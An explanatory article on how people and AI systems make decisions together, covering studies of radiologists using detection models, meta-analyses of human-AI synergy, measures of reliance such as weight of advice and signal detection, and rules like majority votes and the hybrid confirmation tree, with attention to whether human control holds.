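# How people and AI decide together, and whether boundaries on the AI's role hold under time pressure

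## What human-AI teams are and how their results are measured

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that make a decision together. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a detection model, a caseworker who uses a risk score, and a committee that consults a chatbot before it votes. Researchers mostly ask whether the team gets more decisions right than the people or the AI would alone. Regulators and the people affected by the decisions also ask whether a person is still in charge. An arrangement can improve accuracy while weakening human control, or the reverse.

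Research on human-AI teams draws on the older study of collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to solve problems or judge correctly, as distinct from the abilities of its members. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish it from the "wisdom of crowds", which averages the independent guesses of many people who need never meet. Statistical evidence supports treating collective intelligence as a property of the group. A general factor (the "c-factor") predicts how well a group does across a wide range of tasks. This factor correlates with how evenly members share the talking, but not strongly with their average intelligence or with that of the most intelligent member. Some researchers explain such results by the way groups manage memory, attention and reasoning. In recent years, the field has begun to count AI systems as group members.

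Researchers disagree about whether an AI system should be called a "teammate". *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) treats shared goals and complementary work as the essential features of a team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) sorts experiments into clusters and finds it hard to say, for at least one cluster, how the AI was more than a simple tool. The label matters little here because, as *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points out, calling the AI a teammate does not establish that people and the AI will perform well together.

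### Two radiologists and a detection model

In Germany's breast screening programme, for example, radiographers take four X-ray images of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read the images in a viewer with a built-in AI model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 461,818 women.

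The model tags more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist. It also provides a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these images without further help, and the viewer shows an alert and marks the suspect region only if she judges them clear. She then accepts or rejects the alert. Across the 260,739 examinations in which at least one radiologist used the viewer, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

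A boundary is a rule about what the AI may suggest, decide or do, and what only a person may decide. In the German programme, the AI may tag and warn, but only the radiologists may decide to recall a woman. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes other trials with different boundaries. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI was an independent third reader, and a high enough score sent an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had picked it out.

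Human control is the ability of people in the team to understand, refuse, change or stop what the AI contributes, and their actual use of that ability. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) breaks the requirements into four necessary conditions. The overseer needs causal power (enough influence to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A radiologist who can reject an alert but cannot see which region triggered it has causal power but lacks epistemic access. One who has both but does not care enough to look lacks the right intentions. How much power or understanding is enough varies with the setting, and the definition does not specify it.

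### Augmentation and synergy

In the German study, after statistical adjustment, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.7, while the recall rate was about the same. The comparison depends on that adjustment because the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some preferred it for easy examinations. If the adjustment is sound, the result is augmentation, meaning the team does better than the people alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, requires the team to do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. The German study could not test for synergy because it had no arm in which the AI worked alone.

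Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference between augmentation and synergy. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. The team scored 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone, which is augmentation without synergy. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, so the team did better than either people or the AI alone.

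Out of 100 cases, the number the team gets right equals the number the AI gets right, minus the correct AI answers that the person changes to wrong ones, plus the AI errors that the person corrects. For the hotel reviews, the team got 69 right and the AI got 73, so people changed four more correct answers to wrong ones than they corrected errors. For the birds, the team got 90 right and the AI got 73, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Rejecting the AI's answer when it is right is called underreliance, and accepting it when it is wrong is called overreliance. A team usually does some of both, and its accuracy alone is not enough to work out how much of each.

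### What the experiments show on average

The hotel and bird figures come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, an influential synthesis in the field. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

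To compare diagnoses with house prices, they converted every result into Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a correction for small samples:

*g* = correction × (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

A *g* of zero means no difference. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the teams averaged 2.3 points below the baseline.

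For synergy, which compares teams with the better of human or AI alone, the average effect was *g* = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss by the usual conventions. Compared with people alone, the teams scored +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain. These averages show the same pattern as the hotel reviews.

Results varied with the type of task and with whether people or the AI were better at it. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the synergy figure was −0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content such as text or images, it was +0.19. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the positive figure rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so it does not establish synergy in creative work. Relative skill mattered more than the type of task. Teams outperformed both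 the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI (+0.46), but fell well short of the AI when it was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it. That would explain the bird results, though nobody tested it in those experiments. Giving people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

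In more than 95% of the systems in the review, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The result therefore applies mostly to that arrangement. It provides little evidence about procedures such as the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge separately and, if they disagree, a second person makes the decision. It also covers only tasks that people and AI can each attempt alone.

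The search window closed in mid-2023, so the studies mostly involve older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis detected neither a loss nor a gain when it covered only studies from 2022–23, which might have been an early sign of improvement. The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does not support that reading. It covers only generative AI and, as of 26 October 2026, included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

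| Synthesis | Team against people alone | Team against the better of people or AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 review, mostly older AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 synthesis, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

The second row is not good evidence of a decline. The confidence intervals overlap, and the −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others never measured the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction. People checked 30 papers at each stage, which Vaccaro and colleagues call a sanity check. Still, two almost separate bodies of evidence show results in the same direction. In the later one, results on both measures were also better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though that analysis was exploratory.

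Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the original 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and dispute how widely the pessimistic conclusion applies. They found that the typical experiment ran for a single session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition. Synergy was slightly positive in those studies (+0.12) and negative in the rest (−0.17), and it was clearly negative where people got AI explanations without feedback (−0.31). Feedback could plausibly improve synergy, because people who never learn the outcome have little chance to find out when the AI is reliable. But the interval for the feedback studies runs from −0.28 to +0.34, and none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, a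 comparison that would be worth running.

An organisation can find out which works best for its own work by testing people, AI and the combination side by side. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends doing this with randomised trials, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems perform.

### Why accuracy and control need separate measures

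These figures measure performance but don't show who was in charge. For example, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The three arrangements found nearly the same number of cancers, even though no radiologist does the initial reading in the last one. Eisemann and colleagues did a similar calculation for Germany, assuming that nobody reads the examinations the AI tags as normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% increase they measured when radiologists read everything, and more than half of the examinations would not have been read by a human.

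A person can also lose control of a decision while keeping the formal right to make it. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated suggestion replace one's own checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. All of them were free to disagree, but that plainly did not protect them from wrong suggestions. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong far more often than a deployed system would be, so little can be inferred about the size of the drop in ordinary clinics. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a starker case from active conflict, in which officers approved the outputs of AI-assisted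 targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds.

The opposite failure also occurs. Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial of GPT-4, now an old model, in which physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 74% with ordinary resources and 76% when they also had the model. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians kept full authority over their answers, and most of the model's advantage did not carry over to their scores. The trial did not establish why. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, but that is one of several untested explanations.

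In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each decide 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right on 90 of them.

| Reviewer | Times they overrule the AI | AI was wrong | AI was right | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 1 | 96 |

Reviewer A has the final say but never overrules the AI, and is still more accurate than Reviewer B, who overrules it constantly and makes the results worse. Anyone who took frequent overruling as proof of control would rank B above C. Neither column shows whether A read the cases. If a software update cut the AI's own score to 60, A's score would also fall to 60.

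To measure human control, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend. It adds a qualitative review of individual cases because a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. How much control matters depends on why the person is involved. *Don't blame me* (2026) argues that an overseer whose job is to prevent harm needs real understanding and a real chance to change the outcome, but that both may matter less if the person is only there to raise performance.

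Even with good records, it can take years to learn how well people used their control. In the German study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they were certainly using their authority. Some of those rejections will have spared healthy women a recall, and others may have led to missed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn how many did each only after two to three years of follow-up.

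## How people revise a decision after seeing the AI's answer

Most commonly, the AI recommends something and a person accepts or rejects it. Some systems show the recommendation together with the case, so the person may never form a separate opinion. In others, the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise, as the German radiologists did when an alert appeared on images they had judged clear. Researchers learn more from the second arrangement because they know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

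### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the revision directly. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a clinic manager expects 40 patients tomorrow. The AI predicts 60, and she changes her forecast to 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10 / 20 = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the AI's prediction. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. If she and the AI agree from the start, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure the effect of advice that confirms what someone already thought.

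The weight of advice doesn't show whether changing the forecast made it more accurate. If 60 patients turn up, the manager has cut her error from 20 to 10. If 40 turn up, her first forecast was exactly right and her revised one is off by 10. Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. A group's average weight also doesn't show how individuals responded, since it would be 0.5 if half the people ignored the AI and half copied it.

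The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on the AI is:

best weight = (person's error variance) / (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the person's and the AI's errors are equally large, the best weight on the AI's answer is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, the person's error variance is four times the AI's, and the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A manager who always averages their own estimate with that AI's looks balanced but gives the AI's answer too little weight. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, though, and a person and an AI who look at the same evidence will often make similar errors.

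### Telling right advice from wrong

Many decisions, such as whether a dermatologist should order a biopsy, have no halfway point. For these cases researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure separately how well someone can tell a signal from noise and how willing they are to report one. A simple error count mixes the two. With AI advice, the signal is advice that is right. Discrimination is the person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and bias is their readiness to accept advice whatever its quality.

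Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this model to ten datasets, mainly to compare advice with separate judgements. The data contain nearly 42,000 yes-or-no judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking at skin lesions, endoscopists classifying growths in the colon, and online participants trying to spot deepfakes. The model covers only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, on the assumption that nobody changes an answer the AI has just confirmed. Among those cases, the hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. In other words, a low hit rate is underreliance and a high false alarm rate is overreliance. Two formulas turn these rates into discrimination (*d′*) and bias (*c*):

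*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong at all. A positive *c* means the person is reluctant to accept advice, and a negative *c* means they accept it readily.

On average, people accepted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. Someone who accepted 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice would have a *d′* of about 1. So people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much, and they mostly stuck with their own answer. The 34% and 20% figures are inexact because in four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without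 the AI. Berger and colleagues had to infer from the difference between the groups how many people would have changed their minds.

In 100 typical cases from these datasets, the person and the AI are both right in about 56, only the AI is right in 21, only the person is right in 13, and both are wrong in about 10. The first row of the table applies the observed acceptance rates to these cases. To test whether people should simply accept more advice, the next three rows change only readiness and keep discrimination the same. The last row doubles discrimination instead.

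| Reviewer | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, as observed | 13.9 | 2.6 | 73.5 |
| Neutral | 8.7 | 5.4 | 75.9 |
| As ready as the first is reluctant | 4.2 | 8.6 | 77.2 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 13 | 77.0 |
| Reluctant, with doubled discrimination | 12.1 | 1.9 | 76.0 |

Over the first four rows of the table, underreliance (rejecting right advice) falls and overreliance (accepting wrong advice) rises. Accuracy still improves, but only because the AI is right in more of the disagreements than the person is. If each were right in half of them, people who rarely switch to the AI's answer would make as many mistakes as people who often do. Better discrimination between right and wrong advice is the only change in the table that reduces both kinds of error.

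With discrimination this weak, even the ideal level of readiness would produce about 77.5 correct decisions, half a case more than accepting every AI answer. This is a problem for an organisation that wants both accuracy and human control, because it could get most of the available accuracy by telling its staff to trust the AI, and they would then contribute almost nothing.

Readiness to accept advice matters much more in some tasks than in others. In one dataset, people judged fake hotel reviews barely better than chance (51%) while the AI scored 87%, so accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal. In another, people classified the sentiment of book reviews correctly 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Those readers were already close to neutral, which is about right when both sides are similarly accurate. To improve much, they would have had to get better at spotting the AI's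 errors. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how much they leaned on the AI.

### What radiologists did with the AI's probabilities

Yes-or-no answers can show that people reject good advice, but not how they weigh it against what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how 227 professional radiologists do this weighing in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, latest version August).

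The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and unless they ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experimenters separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, uses only the X-ray, so only the radiologists ever saw the history.

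One group of 159 radiologists assessed each patient once. A second group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third groups matter most for studying revision because they let the experimenters compare the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient with and without the AI.

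Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient and used their average assessment as the standard. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with that panel. The main results held when the experimenters kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

The AI matched the panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of patients, the AI scored 0.85 and an optimal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' judgements scored 0.88, so using both could have improved on the AI alone. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their agreement with the panel did not improve on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average deviation from the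 panel by 4%. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions also took about 4% longer.

The radiologists' average performance stayed flat with the AI because gains and losses cancelled out. They did better when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. About 48% of them improved overall. General distrust is not a convincing explanation for the flat average, because the radiologists had seen evidence of the AI's performance and 50 worked examples, and only 16% said in the closing survey that they thought it was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

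To find out how they were combining the evidence, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

Odds are another way to write a probability, so 75% becomes 3 to 1. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more often its score occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it. A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI's score adds to her own reading. In the model that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own judgement nearly full weight.

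This reluctance is consistent with the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, in which wrong suggestions made even very experienced readers less accurate. Reluctant people still accept some bad advice if they can't tell which suggestions are wrong. The reluctant reviewer in the table above rejects most advice but accepts a fifth of the bad advice.

Underweighting also can't explain why the AI made some readings worse. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she should still gain a little. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if this were the only error, and people gave their own evidence its proper weight, access to the AI could never make decisions worse on average. The radiologists must also have been making another mistake.

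### Correlation neglect

That other mistake, correlation neglect, is treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when it is not. Agarwal and colleagues call their more general version "signal dependence neglect". For example, a radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray. If both flag the same shadow, the AI's answer partly repeats what the radiologist already saw, so she should not count it as an independent second opinion.

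Double counting makes people overconfident, but correlation neglect can also make them revise in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition and a radiologist, having seen a suspicious shadow, puts this patient at 60%. The AI gives 30%. Taken alone, that score is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But if the AI normally gives patients with a shadow like this a much higher score, 30% is surprisingly low and should lower her estimate. If she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, she would instead raise her estimate from 60% to about 67%, using the weights from the experiment.

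The experiment also shows signs of correlation neglect. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, while a perfect reasoner with the same information would have given lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by how correlation neglect should affect them. In 22.5% of readings, a person who ignored the overlap would revise in the wrong direction, and there the AI increased the average deviation from the panel by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, such a person would revise in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the deviation by 0.095. In the rest, such a person might go too far, and the deviation rose by 0.032. Weighted by group size, these effects add up to roughly zero, consistent with the overall average.

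The evidence for this account is good but indirect. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from a comparison of models that radiologists reason as if the AI had looked at a different picture, and they had not registered that comparison in advance. They did rule out one alternative, that radiologists revise only upwards because they fear liability for a missed finding. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists revised downwards.

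Seeing the AI's answer may also change how people use information that the AI never had. An INSEAD working paper, *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most informative, but with the AI the pattern reversed, and the radiologists strayed furthest from the benchmark in those cases. A perfect reasoner would also rely on the history a little less when given better information about the image, but the radiologists' loss was about 2.6 times larger than that would justify. They were as active as before but engaged less with the history. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant interaction between AI and history on average. Both results can be true if the harm is concentrated in the cases where history matters most.

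If the crowding-out result holds up, it weakens a standard argument for keeping a human in charge, which is that the human knows things the AI doesn't. A radiologist who pays less attention to the patient's history after seeing the AI's answer still has full authority over the decision, but she is using less of the knowledge that justified giving her that authority.

One response is to teach people to combine the evidence better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that AI assistance would be worth using on many more patients if radiologists did so, but they leave open what kind of training would work. The other is to give people and AI clearly separate roles, so that no one person has to combine their judgements. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, argued for this in a July 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quotes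 him as saying that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Explanations and cognitive forcing

Most attempts to improve how people rely on AI still have them decide after seeing its answer, but change what else they see or do first. The earliest popular idea was to have the AI explain its answers. If it shows which words or part of an image led to an answer, a person should be able to notice when the reasons are bad.

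Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. In two of the tasks, people classified beer reviews and book reviews as positive or negative, and some of them saw the words that had most influenced the AI. The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but the explanations did not add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In signal detection terms, explanations increased readiness but did not change discrimination. This also helps explain the encouraging results of earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues point out that those experiments found benefits only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team, and in that situation anything that makes people accept more advice will raise accuracy.

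Newer analyses have not shown that explanations help. Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions with explanations, covering over 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or bias. In one of the experiments, 116 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation in words and marked regions. Adding the explanation brought no improvement over showing only the AI's diagnosis. The earlier synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explanations. Most of this evidence concerns highlighted words, heat maps and similar aids from older classifiers, so it may not apply to a chatbot that argues for its answer and replies to objections.

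Cognitive forcing instead builds a step into the task that makes people think for themselves, such as having them answer before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The steps also disproportionately helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, who already gain most from other demanding software features. An employer who adopts cognitive forcing therefore can't assume that it will help the staff who most need it.

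Reducing overreliance doesn't always improve reliance, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. In six of Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, participants judged each case themselves before seeing the AI's advice, and across all ten, rejecting correct advice was a larger problem than accepting wrong advice. The analysis didn't isolate the effect of answering first, so it can't show that commitment caused the rejections. It does suggest that forcing people to think is more useful where they tend to accept too much advice.

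A more radical version removes the recommendation altogether. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain a word puzzle in which they saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, one alone, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group got tools for examining the evidence and its uncertainties but no recommendation.

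Benk and Miller also used signal detection, but they applied it to the puzzle itself, so *c* measured how much evidence a person needed before saying the theme was there. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this threshold did. Compared with people who had no help, it was 0.19 lower for those who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People with help said "yes" more readily, so they missed fewer themes but reported more that were not there. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this shift. In the forensic work that inspired the puzzle, it could mean more false accusations.

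Whether the shift is harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is. Participants without help were very cautious, so a lower threshold brought the others closer to neutral, which could be welcome where misses are worse than false alarms. But the interface changed the standard of evidence without anyone choosing to change it, which is a concern for human control. People who knew more about such puzzles were no less affected. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, but their participants were lay people, so the experiment would need to be repeated with professionals before that conclusion could apply to them.

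The group without a recommendation had a threshold 0.09 below that of people with no help, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Between the training rounds and the test, this group improved most at telling real themes from false ones. The design looks promising, but one experiment with 20 puzzles per person is not enough to be sure. The group was also the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

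## Combining human and AI judgements made separately

People who see an AI's answer have to decide whether to believe it, and most of them are not very good at that. An organisation can avoid this problem by having the person judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, then using a fixed rule to combine the two conclusions. The AI also can't influence how the person reads the case. But the rule now settles disagreements that a person used to settle, which again raises the question of who is in control.

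### Majority votes, averages and weights

For yes-or-no questions, the simplest rule is a majority vote. Suppose three people are each right in 70% of cases and their errors are independent, so that when one of them is wrong, the others are no more likely to be wrong than usual. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right in 78.4% of cases. With fifteen such people, the majority would be right in about 95%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the principle in 1785. It also means that a majority does worse than its members when each is wrong more often than right. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

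The usual way to combine two numerical estimates is to average them. The clinic manager from the previous section expects 40 patients and the AI predicts 60, so their average is 50. If 52 turn up, she is 12 too low and the AI is 8 too high. These errors largely cancel, and the average is off by only 2. If 70 turn up, both are too low, and the average is off by 20, halfway between their errors of 30 and 10. The error of the average is never larger than the average of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the true number lies between the estimates. The average can still be further off than the better estimate.

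Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, compare averaging estimates with taking the median, the middle estimate. They cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on a country fair where around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. If a few people had guessed a million pounds, the average would have been far too high, but the median would have stayed the same.

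Both methods can produce inconsistent results when a group has to estimate several connected quantities. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and each expert's own figures multiply correctly. The medians are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total of €2,900 billion. But €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion, so the group's figures contradict each other even though no expert's did.

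If some judges are better than others, the rule can give the better ones more weight. For independent yes-or-no judgements, the best weight is the logarithm of a judge's odds of being right. A person who is right 70% of the time gets log(70/30) = 0.85, and an AI that is right 80% of the time gets log(80/20) = 1.39. The AI then outweighs one such person but not two who agree, since their weights add up to 1.69. If the AI improves to 90%, its weight rises to 2.20 and it outvotes the two people even when they agree. Regularly updating the weights could therefore take a decision away from people without anyone choosing that.

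Weights also have to be estimated from past performance, and a short or noisy record produces bad weights. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that a simple majority vote requires no estimation, which is one reason more sophisticated rules rarely beat it consistently.

### When judges make the same mistakes

All these calculations assumed independent errors. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases. If it is high, a second opinion mostly repeats the first.

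The effect is easiest to see with averages. If two judges have the same typical error and neither leans high or low, then

typical error of their average = typical error of one × √((1 + correlation) / 2)

If two judges each have a typical error of 10 and their errors are independent, averaging their judgements reduces the typical error to 7.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls only to 8.7, and if the correlation is 1, it stays at 10. When the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even thousands of judgements can't bring the typical error below 7.1, the level two independent judges reach.

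Real experts' errors are far from independent. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined individual cancer diagnoses into simulated committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time, and the committees' majority votes were right 70.5% of the time. Independent errors would have raised the committees' accuracy to 75.6%, so the actual gain was only about a third of that expected under independence.

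An AI can be a more useful second judge than an equally accurate person if it makes different mistakes from the first judge. In five of the six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, people's answers matched each other's more closely than they matched the AI's, after adjusting for accuracy. The exception was predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. But the AI's errors were not independent of people's in any of the six datasets.

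### How the hybrid confirmation tree works

A person and an AI can't hold a majority vote, because every disagreement is a tie. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person breaks it:

1. One person and the AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

The outcome is the same as in a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person only sees the cases where their vote matters. If people are right with probability *pH*, the AI with probability *pAI*, and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

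*pH*·*pAI* + *pH*·(1 − *pAI*)·*pH* + (1 − *pH*)·*pAI*·*pH*

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. In the third, only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, which is better than either the people or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so an average case needs 1.38 people. A three-person majority vote in which the third person only breaks ties would need 2.42 people on average.

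The tree loses this advantage over the AI if the AI gets much better. When people are right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only while the AI is right less than about 84.5% of the time. Above that, the second person overrules the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The tree beats a single person as long as the AI is right more than 50% of the time, and it beats a vote of three people once the AI passes 70%.

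It also depends on the errors being independent. Some cases are hard for both people and the AI, for example because the image is blurred or the condition is rare. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy, and that people get 80% of these right and the AI 90%. In the remaining cases, people get only 30% right and the AI 40%. Their overall accuracies are still 70% and 80%, and their errors are still independent within each kind of case.

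| | Independent errors | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority vote of three people | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Cases that go to a second person | 38% | 30% |
| First person and AI agree on a wrong answer | 6% | 10% |

The tree now does slightly worse than the AI alone, although nobody's average accuracy has changed. The error correlation between a person and the AI in this example is only about 0.22. The last two rows are worrying for anyone who monitors such a system. Shared errors lead to fewer disagreements, so the system seems to run more smoothly while more wrong answers go through without a second person seeing them.

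The real data roughly matched this. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. It beat a three-person majority vote in all of them, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat votes of fifteen people. But it did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than people. Their model predicts this result once it includes the error correlations they measured.

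Most AI models give a probability, and the cut-off above which it counts as a "yes" can also change the tree's decisions considerably. With a cut-off of zero, the AI always answers yes, so the final answer is yes if either person says yes. With the highest cut-off, the AI always answers no, so both people have to say yes. A cancer screening programme might want a low cut-off because missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, and an investor might want a high one. Choosing the cut-off means deciding which errors to accept, but that choice could easily be left to whoever installs the software.

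### Comparing the tree with AI advice

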